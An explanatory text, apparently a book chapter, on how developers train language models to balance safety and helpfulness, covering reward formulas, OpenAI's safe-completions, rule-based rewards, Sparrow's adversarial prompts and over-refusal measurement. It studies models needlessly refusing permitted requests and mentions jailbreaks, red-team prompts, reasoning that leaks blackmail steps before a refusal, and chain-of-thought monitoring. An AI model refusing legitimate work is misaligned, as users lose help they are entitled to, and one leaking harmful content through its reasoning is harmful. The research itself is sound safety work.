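When the helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, small grading mistakes matter less than they do with a heavy additive penalty. In the example of the nurse who asks about a painkiller, a precise answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 earns 0.81 even if the safety model wrongly gives it 0.9 instead of 1. A vague answer with a helpfulness score of 0.5 and a safety score of 1 earns only 0.5. But if the safety model misclassifies the precise answer as a serious violation and gives it 0.4, that answer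 earns 0.36, less than the vague one.

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores can give a harmful answer and a useless refusal the same reward. A complete bomb recipe might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and a wholly useless refusal 0 and 1, so both get a reward of 0. If a model gave only these two answers to a prompt, training would not favour the refusal. A sum with equal weights also ties them, at 1 each, but a developer can break that tie by giving safety more weight. No weight can break the tie in a product, so a good refusal needs a helpfulness score above 0.

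### How OpenAI scores a refusal

Yuan and colleagues solved this problem by counting two kinds of helpfulness. An answer is directly helpful if it does what the user asked, and indirectly helpful if it serves the user's wellbeing and wider goals, for example by explaining a refusal clearly and suggesting a safe alternative. A high score on either kind gives a high $h$. The curt apology and refusal that Mu and colleagues considered ideal for a malware request would therefore earn less than a refusal that pointed the user towards something useful.

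The safety score is graded too. An answer that complies with the policy gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a borderline or minor violation gets a score in between. This grading rewards the model for making an unsafe answer less harmful, even before it learns to avoid violations altogether.

OpenAI also changed what the policy judges. Its older models learned to decide whether to answer a request mainly from its apparent intent, which made them easy to mislead. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, for the same technical details about igniting a pyrogen (a material used in fireworks) from a distance in two differently worded questions. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

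For illicit behaviour, the newer policy restricts answers that would meaningfully help someone trying to cause harm. Detailed instructions and troubleshooting count as meaningful help, while a general overview usually doesn't, so a model may describe car thieves' common methods but not explain how to carry them out. If a user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

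As with GPT-4's refusals, OpenAI first teaches the model this kind of answer by example. The training program gives a reasoning model the request together with the relevant policy and asks it to choose between three kinds of response:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a safe-completion, which gives general guidance without operational detail
- a refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives

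Another model with access to the policy removes unsafe examples. OpenAI then fine-tunes the model on the remaining reasoning and answers but leaves the policy out of the prompt, so the model has to learn to recall and apply it. Reinforcement learning with the product reward follows, and both reward models score only the final answer.

The safety score measures how well an answer follows the written policy, which makes safe-completions closer to a rule-based reward than Llama 2 or Safe RLHF is. Yuan and colleagues explain what each reward model scores but don't describe its training data, so it isn't clear how much human labelling is involved.

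### Testing safe-completions

OpenAI made two comparisons. For the first, it trained two models with a setup like o4-mini's and changed only the safety training, teaching one to refuse and the other to give safe-completions. The second compared o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, with the reasoning version of GPT-5.

All four models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times each. Two thirds of the prompts concerned illicit behaviour. A reasoning model judged whether each answer was safe under the relevant policy, and rated the safe ones from 1 (no value) to 4 (a full answer). It also sorted the prompts by intent, classing those that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose as dual-use.

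| Prompts | Matched pair: effect of safe-completions | GPT-5 compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar safety, slightly more helpful | Safer and more helpful |
| Dual-use | Safer, slightly more helpful | 9 points safer, more helpful |
| Malicious | Similar safety, over 1 point more helpful | 10 points safer, much more helpful |

The safety differences in the last column are in percentage points, and helpfulness is on the four-point scale. In the matched pair, safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. OpenAI thinks the additional failures were probably not very serious.

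The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts partly reflects the rating scale. A bare refusal gets 1, a refusal that teaches the user something about safety gets 2, and a useful alternative can get 3. A model that learns to add advice to its refusals will therefore score higher almost by definition, whether or not someone asking for a weapon wants that advice.

Human reviewers provide a useful check because OpenAI didn't show them its policy. Three to five people judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The table shows the share of answers they considered safe or borderline safe, and how often they found each model's answer more helpful. The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties.

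| Model | Safe answers | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched pair, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 90% | 56% |

Safe-completions also made the remaining failures less severe. In the matched pair, the number of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. On 620 separate prompts about biological risks, an automatic grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. These are shares of the unsafe answers, so they don't show how often either model gave one. In the matched pair, both models were about equally safe on the biology prompts, but the one trained on safe-completions scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

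The matched pair is the better evidence that the new safety training caused the improvement. GPT-5 and o3 also differ in their design, data and general ability, so comparing them mainly shows what users gained from the newer model. Neither comparison isolates the effect of multiplying $h$ by $s$, because the safe-completions model also had different examples to imitate and different standards for a good answer. To test the formula alone, OpenAI would have to keep the examples and standards the same and replace $h \cdot s$ with a weighted sum.

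*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) offers some indirect evidence about adding scores together. Plaut trained four open models on simulated tool-use tasks, such as deleting files to free up disk space. A grader scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness, and the models learned from pairs in which one attempt had a higher average of the two scores. The models ended up on the same trade-off line as models trained on one score at a time. None learned to be both very safe and very helpful, although the data contained attempts that were both.

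How Plaut selected pairs may help to explain this. He kept only pairs whose averages differed by at least 2 points, so the training data could never include a comparison between an attempt that scored 3 for both qualities (an average of 3) and a perfectly safe but useless one (an average of 1.5). Multiplying the scores would give 9 and 0, the largest gap possible. However, Plaut didn't test a product, and he trained directly on preference pairs (a method called DPO) instead of using reinforcement learning with a reward.

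### Safe-completions in 2026

OpenAI still uses the term "safe completion", but its recent publications don't confirm that it still uses the formula. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes training the model to "safely respond" to prompts that could permit biological misuse, and reports how often its outputs were not unsafe. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section called "Safe Completions" and uses the safe completion rate as its main safety measure. That rate only measures how often the model's answers and actions don't break the policy, so a bare refusal would count as a safe completion. OpenAI measures over-refusal separately.

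OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and is more helpful on legitimate ones. In biology, unsafe answers fell from 5.7% to 0.2% on the most dangerous prompts and from 8.9% to 3.0% on dual-use prompts, but over-refusal of harmless prompts rose from 1.1% to 2.2%.

OpenAI also still uses refusals. GPT-6 Astra has a stricter setting for biology that replaces full answers with safe-completions on more dual-use prompts. In cybersecurity, where OpenAI considers the model especially dangerous, the stricter setting makes it refuse most dual-use requests that it would normally answer. OpenAI applies that setting to accounts it considers higher risk.

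## Running the training: prompts, starting point and what gets scored

Whichever formula combines the scores, reinforcement learning applies it only to answers the model writes during training, so a model that never writes a good refusal never gets a reward for one. Penalties alone don't solve this, because a penalty makes a bad answer less likely and shifts probability to whatever else the model tends to write. Suppose a model responds to requests for malware with code 90% of the time, a lecture 9% of the time and a brief refusal 1% of the time. If a penalty eliminates the code and the other two answers keep their proportions, the model will lecture the user 90% of the time.

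### Starting from good refusals

Many training programs sample a group of answers to each prompt and compare them with one another. If the model writes an acceptable refusal with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $k$ answers contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A group of eight answers has a 7.7% chance of containing at least one acceptable refusal if 1% of the model's answers are acceptable refusals, and a 94% chance if 30% are. In a group without one, the model can learn only which of its bad answers is least bad. If all eight earn the same reward, GRPO has no difference to learn from. Larger groups would help, but a model that writes acceptable refusals 1% of the time would need about 284 answers per prompt to reach 94%.

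Reinforcement learning takes much less training if the model already refuses well some of the time. Developers therefore fine-tune the model on good answers first, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's artificial refusals. For this warm-up, Mu and colleagues reused the ideal answers they had generated to fit the weights of their rule reward. These included both refusals and helpful answers to requests the model should answer. The table compares the performance of medium-sized models with and without the warm-up.

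| Training | Answers free of disallowed content | Allowed requests answered | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful examples only | 71.1% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Helpful examples and warm-up | 89.7% | 90.0% | 56.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with rule reward, no warm-up | 95.8% | 88.8% | 61.7% |
| Warm-up, then reinforcement learning without rule reward | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
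| Warm-up, then reinforcement learning with rule reward | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |

The warm-up alone made the model much safer, but it also made it refuse more allowed requests. Reinforcement learning with the rule reward then reversed about half of that increase. This is probably because fine-tuning trains the model only on good answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the model also writes needless refusals and gets lower rewards for them.

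The run without a warm-up went better than expected from the arithmetic above. Its starting model wrote no ideal hard refusals in the evaluation, yet after reinforcement learning 61.7% of its hard refusals were ideal. This is probably because the rule reward gives partial credit. A judgemental refusal scores higher than malicious code, and a refusal without the judgement scores higher still, so the model can improve in steps that it already sometimes takes by chance. It would probably have learned very little from a reward that gave points only for a perfect refusal.

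Skipping the warm-up mainly increased over-refusal. The model trained without it refused 11.2% of allowed requests, compared with 6.3% for the model trained with it. The difference in safety was within the margin of error.

The warm-up also reduces the KL penalty, which depends on how far the model moves from its starting point. With $\beta$ at 0.05, making a set of refusals 90 times as likely, from 1% to 90%, lowers the reward for each by $0.05 \times \ln 90$, or about 0.23 points. Starting from 30%, the penalty is about 0.05. Both are small next to a typical rule reward, so the bigger obstacle is that the model rarely writes these refusals before the warm-up.

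### Finding violations to penalise

The same arithmetic applies to violations, because training can penalise a violation only if one occurs. Suppose that 0.5% of answers to ordinary questions break a rule, compared with 20% of answers to hostile prompts. Then only 3.9% of groups of eight answers to ordinary questions would contain a violation, compared with 83% for hostile prompts. Sparrow's starting model rarely produced harmful text unless a user tried to elicit it, so Glaese and colleagues included many such attempts in its training.

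Sparrow learned one message at a time, with the conversation so far as the prompt. The conversations came from four sources:

- questions from ELI5, a public collection of requests for simple explanations
- conversations with people, some of them hostile, cut off at a random point
- hostile questions written by Chinchilla, the language model on which Sparrow was based
- conversations that Sparrow had held with itself earlier in training

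In the last of these, known as self-play, Sparrow wrote both sides of the conversation. The training program added each message to the conversation and stored the result as a later prompt, up to 12 messages. Messages that Sparrow wrote as the user earned only the preference reward, with no penalty for breaking rules. This makes sense, since a simulated user who kept to the rules would be less likely to provoke Sparrow into breaking them.

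The program stored a conversation only if the latest message had a valid format and scored above a minimum reward. This kept nonsense out of later prompts, but it probably also excluded some conversations in which Sparrow had just broken a rule, giving Sparrow less practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

In versions trained directly from Chinchilla, without web search, combining the rule reward with hostile prompts reduced violations most, probably because hostile prompts draw out violations and the rule reward then penalises them. Hostile prompts helped even without the rule reward, perhaps because the preference reward model had learned that people dislike some violations, such as insults.

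Training on a preference reward alone can reduce some violations while encouraging others. Sparrow broke rules more easily after such training, but Mu and colleagues' model became safer. After reinforcement learning with only helpfulness data, the share of their medium-sized model's answers free of disallowed content rose from 71.1% to 84.9%. They suggest that the data encouraged politeness, which may go along with safety. The two results are compatible because Sparrow's testers tried to make it break rules, including rules against things users may enjoy, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings, while Mu and colleagues used a fixed set of prompts and looked only for disallowed content.

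The finished Sparrow also had a warm-up, on replies that people had preferred and on replies from hostile conversations in which it had broken no rule. When it answers a user, it writes eight candidate replies, four of them using web search results, and shows the one with the highest score:

$$R_{\text{rerank}} = \sigma\big(R_{\text{preference}}-\bar R_{\text{preference}}\big)\times\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

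Here $\bar R_{\text{preference}}$ is the average preference score on a separate set of conversations, $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule $i$, and $n$ is the number of rules. Glaese and colleagues added the two rewards in training but multiplied them here.

The formula penalises a single violation only lightly. Suppose the rule model gives a reply a 10% chance of following one of 23 rules and a 100% chance of following the others. The second factor is then $0.1^{1/23}$, or about 0.90, so the reply loses only a tenth of its score. A reply with an average preference score could make up that loss by scoring about 0.2 points higher. The selection step is therefore more useful for screening out replies that break several rules than replies that break one.

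The 8% violation rate reported for Sparrow probably reflects this selection step as well as the training. It is an average over 18 rules, so it is a poor guide to how often Sparrow breaks any one of them, such as the rule against medical advice. It also leaves out conversations where the tester was unsure whether Sparrow had broken the rule.

### The mix of prompts

Mu and colleagues used about 6,700 safety-related prompts, 5,871 of them for training. Human labellers marked 2,679 of the training prompts as calling for a hard refusal, 2,679 for compliance and 513 for a soft refusal. The compliance prompts included ordinary requests and borderline ones, such as requests to classify harmful text.

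The rule reward didn't use the human labels, though. It relied on automatic labels to decide which response type each prompt required, and these sometimes differed:

| Automatic label | Training prompts | Agreement with human label | Disagreements (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 2,855 | 85% | 430 |
| Hard refusal | 2,537 | 90% | 250 |
| Soft refusal | 479 | 96% | 20 |

On about 12% of the prompts, the rule reward favoured a response type that the human annotators would not have chosen. Even a perfect grader couldn't prevent this, because it would be checking the answer against the wrong rules. If the human labels are right, most of these errors trained the model to answer requests it should have refused.

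When Mu and colleagues changed the ratio of hard-refusal prompts to compliance prompts, they saw a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the right response type earns 1 point and the wrong one loses 1 point, and the model can't tell certain requests apart. If a share $q$ of those requests should be refused, refusing all of them earns an average of

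$$q-(1-q) = 2q-1$$

At $q=0.5$, refusing and answering both earn an average reward of 0. At $q=0.6$, refusing earns 0.2 and answering loses 0.2, so the model learns to refuse every request it finds ambiguous. Changing the mix therefore resembles changing the weights, but it mainly affects these ambiguous requests. A model that can tell a bomb request from a baking question should learn the right response to each under almost any mix.

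The researchers also varied how many of the safety-related prompts they used in training. Using more prompts made the model safer and slightly increased over-refusal, but it improved the style of refusals most. This fits the earlier finding that training on the preference reward alone eliminated the ideal style. The rule reward has to counteract that effect, and it can do so only on prompts where the training program applies it.

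In the standard run, the model was trained on roughly a quarter as many soft-refusal prompts as compliance prompts (the published counts are closer to a fifth), and its soft refusals were poor. Using as many soft-refusal prompts as compliance prompts improved the style of these refusals without harming the other safety results. Soft refusals are the most complicated response type, with 18 relevant propositions, so it isn't surprising that about 500 prompts were too few.

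Mu and colleagues present these results as charts from medium-sized models, without exact figures. The charts support the direction of each effect, but a developer would still have to find the right mix for a new model by experiment.

### Refusing because of harmless wording

Training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts doesn't guarantee that a model learns to tell them apart for the right reason. A request for help making a fake testimonial video has a harmful aim, but it also contains harmless phrases such as "Can you help me" and "create a video". A model that learns to refuse this request may also learn to associate those phrases with refusing. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call such phrases refusal triggers in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*.

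The team asked GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each training request while keeping everything else. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to access the cabinet legally and securely. The team then had GPT-4o answer the new version to check that it was harmless. They also wrote three looser versions of each request, the last of which could drop details such as the cabinet.

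They then fine-tuned an uncensored version of Llama 3 on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with answers. Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests. After training, it refused 71.4% of them and 45.4% of the loosest versions, even though the harmless examples had 80% of the weight. In a similar experiment with Llama 2, the harmless requests the model refused were also closer to the triggers in its internal representations than those it answered. That is only a correlation, but the gap in refusal rates between the close and loose versions supports the same explanation.

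Adding more harmless examples doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and "Can you help me" appears in 30% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. About 86% of the prompts with that phrase should then be refused. Adding harmless prompts lowers that share only if they contain the phrase, so adding thousands without it would leave the share at 86%.

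Xue and colleagues therefore used the cleaned-up requests themselves as harmless training examples. They compared these 248 examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. One of their experiments used reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward for whether an answer was harmful:

| Requests | Before training | With general examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
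| Harmless requests refused, JailbreakBench | 10.0% | 67.0% | 18.0% |
| Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench (hard prompts) | 16.8% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| Everyday requests refused, Koala | 5.0% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Harmful requests not refused, SorryBench | 85.7% | 8.2% | 25.3% |
| Harmful requests not refused, HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0.3% | 9.7% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal, but the model also refused fewer harmful requests. On SorryBench, the share of these requests it didn't refuse was three times as high as with the general examples. The method improves the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but the model still refused more than half of the hard harmless prompts in OR-Bench.

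With the general examples, the model refused almost all of the hard harmless prompts but hardly any more of the everyday requests in Koala than before. A developer who tested only ordinary requests could therefore miss this kind of over-refusal.

The safety figures may exaggerate the drawback of the matched examples, because the team detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". An answer that safely discusses a harmful topic without one of those phrases counts as a successful attack. Grading whole answers could show how many of the extra failures were harmful.

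The experiments also help explain why OpenAI kept GPT-4's rewritten prompts so close to the disallowed originals. When Xue and colleagues fine-tuned the model on looser versions of the harmless requests, its refusal rate on Koala rose from 21.1% to between 54.6% and 60.3%, although it also complied with fewer of the harmful requests.

### Scoring the answer or the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, so the developer must decide which text the penalty should depend on. In OpenAI's safe-completions training, both reward models score only the final answer.

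Scoring only the answer still affects the reasoning. In the usual setup, the training program calculates the reward from the answer but applies it to every token the model wrote, including the reasoning. Reasoning that tends to lead to well-scored answers therefore becomes more common, even though no grader has read it.

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) gave the model's reasoning a separate reward. They had earlier given 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models and found that the models' reasoning rarely covered how to carry out a harmful request. When it did, the answers tended to be more harmful. Kim and Kumar argue that a model that avoids harmful interpretations altogether can't properly judge an ambiguous request and so refuses too often.

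Their method, SEAR, rewards harmful reasoning and safe answers at the same time. On harmful prompts, the two rewards are

$$r_{\text{reasoning}} = \min\big(H(z),\,0.3\big), \qquad r_{\text{answer}} = 1-H(y)$$

where $z$ is the reasoning, $y$ is the answer and $H$ is the highest harmfulness score from OpenAI's moderation software, which rates text in several categories. The cap of 0.3 limits the reward for extreme content. On harmless prompts, the model earned a reward for helpfulness instead.

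Adding the two rewards and applying the total to the whole text didn't work. The answers quickly became safe, but then the model's reasoning kept getting more harmful and its answers to harmless requests got worse. When the researchers stopped training on examples whose answers were already fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful, which was the opposite of what they wanted.

A single total doesn't show how much each part of the text contributed to it. Suppose one attempt scores 0.3 for its reasoning and 0.6 for its answer, and another scores 0 and 1. The totals are 0.9 and 1, so training favours everything in the second attempt, including reasoning that explored nothing. Kim and Kumar solved this by comparing the reasoning and the answers separately within each group of eight attempts. Training then favours the reasoning from the first attempt and the answer from the second.

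| Reward | Safety and compliance score | Answer safety after forced harmful reasoning, ClearHarm | Answer safety after forced harmful reasoning, Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| Both rewards applied to the whole text | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Separate rewards (SEAR) | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.815 |

The first score combines the model's resistance to attacks with the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it answered. It is the quadratic mean of the two rates (the square root of the average of their squares), which gives unbalanced models a higher score than a simple average would. A model that refused everything would still score 0.71. For the other two columns, the researchers replaced the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text and let the model continue.

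Kim and Kumar averaged the weights from four training runs for each method, which makes the comparison less dependent on luck. However, they tested the method only on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The moderation software that measured safety in the last two columns also supplied the rewards, and the gains in those columns are small, so an independent grader would be a useful check.

SEAR also creates a new risk, because the model learns to write harmful material in its reasoning before giving a safe answer. In one published example, the model describes steps for blackmailing someone and then refuses. A user who can read the reasoning may get much of the information that the model refuses to give in its answer.

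Another reason to score only the answer is that penalising the reasoning may make it less informative to the people and systems that oversee the model. Scoring answers still puts indirect pressure on the reasoning, but this seems to have done little damage so far. OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the frontier scales it examined didn't appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor.

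## Measuring the result against human safety labels

A safety score means little without a measure of over-refusal, so Mu and colleagues report two rates together. One is the share of all answers that contain no disallowed content ($s$), and the other is the share of safe requests that the model doesn't refuse ($u$). They combine the two into a single score, F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2su}{s+u}$$

This is the formula used earlier for graders, but here it combines two rates for a finished chatbot instead of a classifier's precision and recall. The result is low if either rate is low. A model that refuses everything has an $s$ of 100% and a $u$ of 0%, so its simple average is 50 but its F1 is 0.

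Other papers use the name F1 for a different score. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) counts a refusal as detecting a harmful request, so refusing a harmless request is a false alarm. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a model that refused everything would score 67 on this measure. F1 scores from different papers therefore shouldn't go in the same table.

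### The three models

Mu and colleagues compared three models of about GPT-4's size, each with a different kind of training:

- Helpful-only training used examples and comparisons that covered helpfulness and contained no requests for unsafe content.
- Training on human labels added safety data. For each safety-related prompt, annotators collected four answers, rated them from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal one. The ratings went into the preference reward model, and the ideal answers became examples for fine-tuning.
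- Training with the rule reward used the helpful-only preference reward model, the fitted rule reward and a warm-up on synthetic ideal answers.

The second and third models learned from different examples as well as different rewards, so the comparison is between two complete methods.

For the human evaluation, the team took prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and kept those its moderation software flagged as unsafe. It added 198 safe prompts from XSTest, a test made up partly of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Each model answered each prompt once. Researchers on the team then decided what type of response each prompt called for and what type each model had given. They saw the answers in random order, without the models' names.

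| Training | Answers with disallowed content | Safe requests refused | $s$ | $u$ | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 21 of 330 | 5 of 268 | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 0 of 330 | 41 of 268 | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule reward | 9 of 330 | 8 of 268 | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

(The counts are worked out from the published percentages. These fit 330 answers and 268 safe requests, although the paper says there were 353 prompts, 283 of them safe.)

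Training with the rule reward gave the highest F1. It produced 9 more harmful answers than training with human labels, but 33 fewer needless refusals. On this set of prompts, a developer should prefer it unless one harmful answer is as bad as nearly four needless refusals. It also produced 12 fewer harmful answers than helpful-only training, with 3 more refusals, which looks like a good trade for almost any developer.

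The team also ran automatic tests. The first three rows below come from 1,338 prompts that researchers had labelled by hand. The last three rows show the share of answers to 790 unsafe WildChat prompts that each of three classifiers marked as free of disallowed content.

| Test | Helpful-only | Human labels | Rule reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own prompts, $s$ | 87.0% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Own prompts, $u$ | 97.8% | 84.4% | 95.0% |
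| Own prompts, F1 | 92.1 | 91.1 | 94.4 |
| XSTest, $u$ | 99.5% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| WildChat, team's own grader | 69.3% | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| WildChat, team's moderation model | 73.7% | 99.0% | 95.9% |
| WildChat, Meta's Llama Guard 2 | 85.7% | 98.8% | 95.2% |

### How much the F1 lead means

In the human evaluation, the rule reward leads human labels by 5.4 points, or about 3.7 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. It leads helpful-only training by 1.3 points, or about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. These calculations treat the three sets of results as independent. All three models answered the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison might be more precise, but the paper doesn't give one.

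The mix of prompts is a bigger problem than sampling error. Only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a hard refusal, but $s$ covers the answers to all of them, and a safe prompt rarely leads to disallowed content. A model that fulfilled every request, including the harmful ones, would still have an $s$ of about 80% and an F1 of 89, only slightly below the 91.7 for human labels. A model that refused every request would get 0. Excessive caution therefore lowers F1 far more than excessive compliance does, which is how a model with no safety training scored higher than one trained on careful safety labels.

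A rough correction is to measure safety only on the 70 prompts that called for a refusal. If all the harmful answers were replies to those prompts, the helpful-only model answered 30% of them harmfully and the rule-reward model 13%. The F1 scores then become 81.7 for helpful-only training, 91.7 for human labels and 91.8 for the rule reward. The rule reward's lead over human labels shrinks to 0.1 points, while its lead over helpful-only training grows to 10. These figures depend on that assumption, and 70 prompts is a small sample. Even so, it is probably fairer than the headline scores to say that the rule reward strikes about as good a balance as human labels, with more harmful answers and fewer refusals.

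The automatic test has a better mix, since 750 of its 1,338 prompts called for some kind of refusal. On this test, the rule reward scores 3.3 points higher than human labels (about 2.5 standard errors) and 2.3 points higher than helpful-only training (about 2.0). But the same grader and propositions that produced the training reward also judged the results. Mu and colleagues reduced the overlap by using new prompts and replacing the fitted weights with simple yes-or-no thresholds. They acknowledge that the grader may still make the same mistakes in the test as in training.

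The human evaluation avoids that problem, but the evaluators belonged to the team that developed the method. Although the models' names were hidden, someone who had worked with the models for months could probably tell them apart by their refusals. In the published examples, the rule-reward model refuses two different requests with the same sentence, beginning "My apologies", and the human-label model refuses both with another stock sentence, beginning "Sorry". OpenAI's later tests of safe-completions were a stronger check because the reviewers hadn't seen the policy.

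### Where human labels did better

The WildChat results clearly favour human labels. Each model answered the 790 unsafe prompts five times, giving 3,950 answers per model. The team's own grader flagged disallowed content in about 157 of the rule-reward model's answers and about 7 of the human-label model's. Llama Guard 2, the only one of the three classifiers built outside OpenAI, showed a smaller gap, flagging 4.8% of the rule-reward model's answers and 1.2% of the human-label model's. By its count, the rule reward removed about two thirds of the helpful-only model's harmful answers, and human labels removed more than 90%.

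One likely cause is that software had mislabelled some training prompts as safe. On those prompts, the rule reward favoured answers that the annotators would have refused to give. The human-label model instead learned from the annotators' decisions.

Training on human labels also produced better refusal style, although rules should have an advantage there because the policy specifies exactly what a hard refusal should contain. Among the medium-sized models, 93.8% of the human-label model's hard refusals were in the ideal style, compared with 76.7% for the rule-reward model. A preference reward model can learn a precise rule very well when it has enough careful examples from experienced annotators.

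XSTest probably understates how much the human-label model over-refused. The model refused only 9 of the 198 XSTest prompts in the automatic test. The human evaluation used the same prompts plus about 85 other safe ones, so most of the model's 41 needless refusals there must have been on the other prompts. Real users had written those, and moderation software had flagged them. The model seems to have handled permitted requests on sensitive subjects badly, though it coped fairly well with XSTest prompts such as a joke about killing a computer process.

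None of the three kinds of training clearly damaged the models' general abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the rule-reward model scored 74.4%, compared with 75.9% for helpful-only training and 75.6% for human labels. Each figure has a standard error of nearly a point, so the differences could be due to chance. Results were also close on three other tests, which covered science questions, everyday inference and word prediction. None of these tests measures the quality of the models' writing.

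### Why the first human-label model refused everything

The human-label model in these comparisons was the team's second attempt. The first, trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones, refused every safe prompt. A simplified version of the reward model's training shows how that ratio causes this problem.

Suppose the reward model can see only whether an answer is a refusal and gives refusals a bonus of $d$ points. If $n_{\text{good}}$ comparisons favour the refusal and $n_{\text{bad}}$ favour the other answer, the pairwise logistic loss is smallest when

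$$d = \ln\frac{n_{\text{good}}}{n_{\text{bad}}}$$

With three good refusals for every bad one, the bonus is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points. A real reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it can learn that refusals suit some requests and not others. But if it learns this poorly, some or all of the bonus carries over to safe requests. A helpful answer that should score 1.2 points above a refusal might then score only 0.1 above it.

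This would explain why Mu and colleagues found nearly equal scores for refusals and helpful answers on safe prompts. Refusals were also the best answers to harmful prompts, so a model trained on this reward loses almost nothing by refusing everything, and a refusal is much easier to write than a good answer.

The safety data was a tiny part of the comparisons, but it probably contained most of what the reward model could learn about refusing. The other comparisons came from conversations with no requests for unsafe content, where refusals would have been rare. A small, unbalanced part of a dataset can therefore determine a model's behaviour if no other part covers the same subject.

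This can happen without any annotator making a mistake. A person who ranks a polite refusal above a malware program is right, but a dataset full of such judgements can still teach a model to refuse cake recipes. The original instructions called for diverse answers to each prompt but didn't specify how many safe prompts should include a refusal. When developers turn rules into comparisons, they have to get both the individual judgements and their proportions right for every trait that matters. If the data contains no refusals that lecture the user, for example, the reward model has no direct way to learn that lecturing is bad.

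A rule reward avoids this step because the grader scores each refusal directly, regardless of how common refusals were in earlier datasets. The synthetic comparisons used to set the rule weights could also be unbalanced, but each response type has its own weights. A preference for refusing malware requests therefore can't carry over to baking questions unless the software mislabels those questions.

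### Building balanced comparisons

Developers who prefer to keep a single learned reward can put the balance into the data. NVIDIA did this for the model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). It started with harmful prompts from public safety datasets, added safe prompts to balance them, and generated one pair of answers for each prompt:

| Prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
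| Harmful | A safe response, such as a refusal | A harmful answer, obtained with a jailbreak or by asking directly |
| Safe | A normal answer that a safety classifier accepts | A needless refusal, written from a template |

Five open models wrote candidate answers. NVIDIA filtered the answers, then randomly chose one preferred and one rejected answer for each prompt. Every safe prompt therefore comes with a bad refusal, whereas only a third of safe prompts did in the first dataset Mu and colleagues collected. If there are as many safe prompts as harmful ones, good and bad refusals are equally common, and the bonus $d$ in the simplified calculation is zero.

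NVIDIA mixed these pairs with human preference data on helpfulness and trained a reward model that reasons about two answers before scoring them. Its description of the safety data includes no test of the balance itself, so it isn't clear how much over-refusal the method prevents. The pairs are also fairly crude, because they contrast a safe answer with a harmful or unhelpful one but not a kind refusal with a cold one. A model might write needless refusals that look quite unlike the templates.

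NVIDIA later added a written response policy, which *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes as the main advance in its safety data over Nano. For each prompt, the policy specifies whether the model should offer support such as a helpline, refuse with a brief explanation, or answer the harmless part of the request. These options resemble the response types that Mu and colleagues used, although NVIDIA applied them when it wrote training examples. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused Nano's preference data, including the safety pairs, which saves a lot of work but also carries over any gaps in the original data.

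### Adding rules to a flawed preference reward

The full results for the over-cautious and outdated preference reward models show what a rule reward can correct without retraining the preference reward, and with what trade-offs. All the chatbots in the table are medium-sized.

| Preference data | Rule reward | Answers free of disallowed content | Allowed requests answered | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
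|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human safety labels | No | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
| Human safety labels | Yes | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% |
| Outdated safety labels | No | 96.8% | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| Outdated safety labels | Yes | 97.9% | 90.8% | 75.2% |
| 518 human-labelled answers | No | 94.9% | 71.5% | 1.2% |

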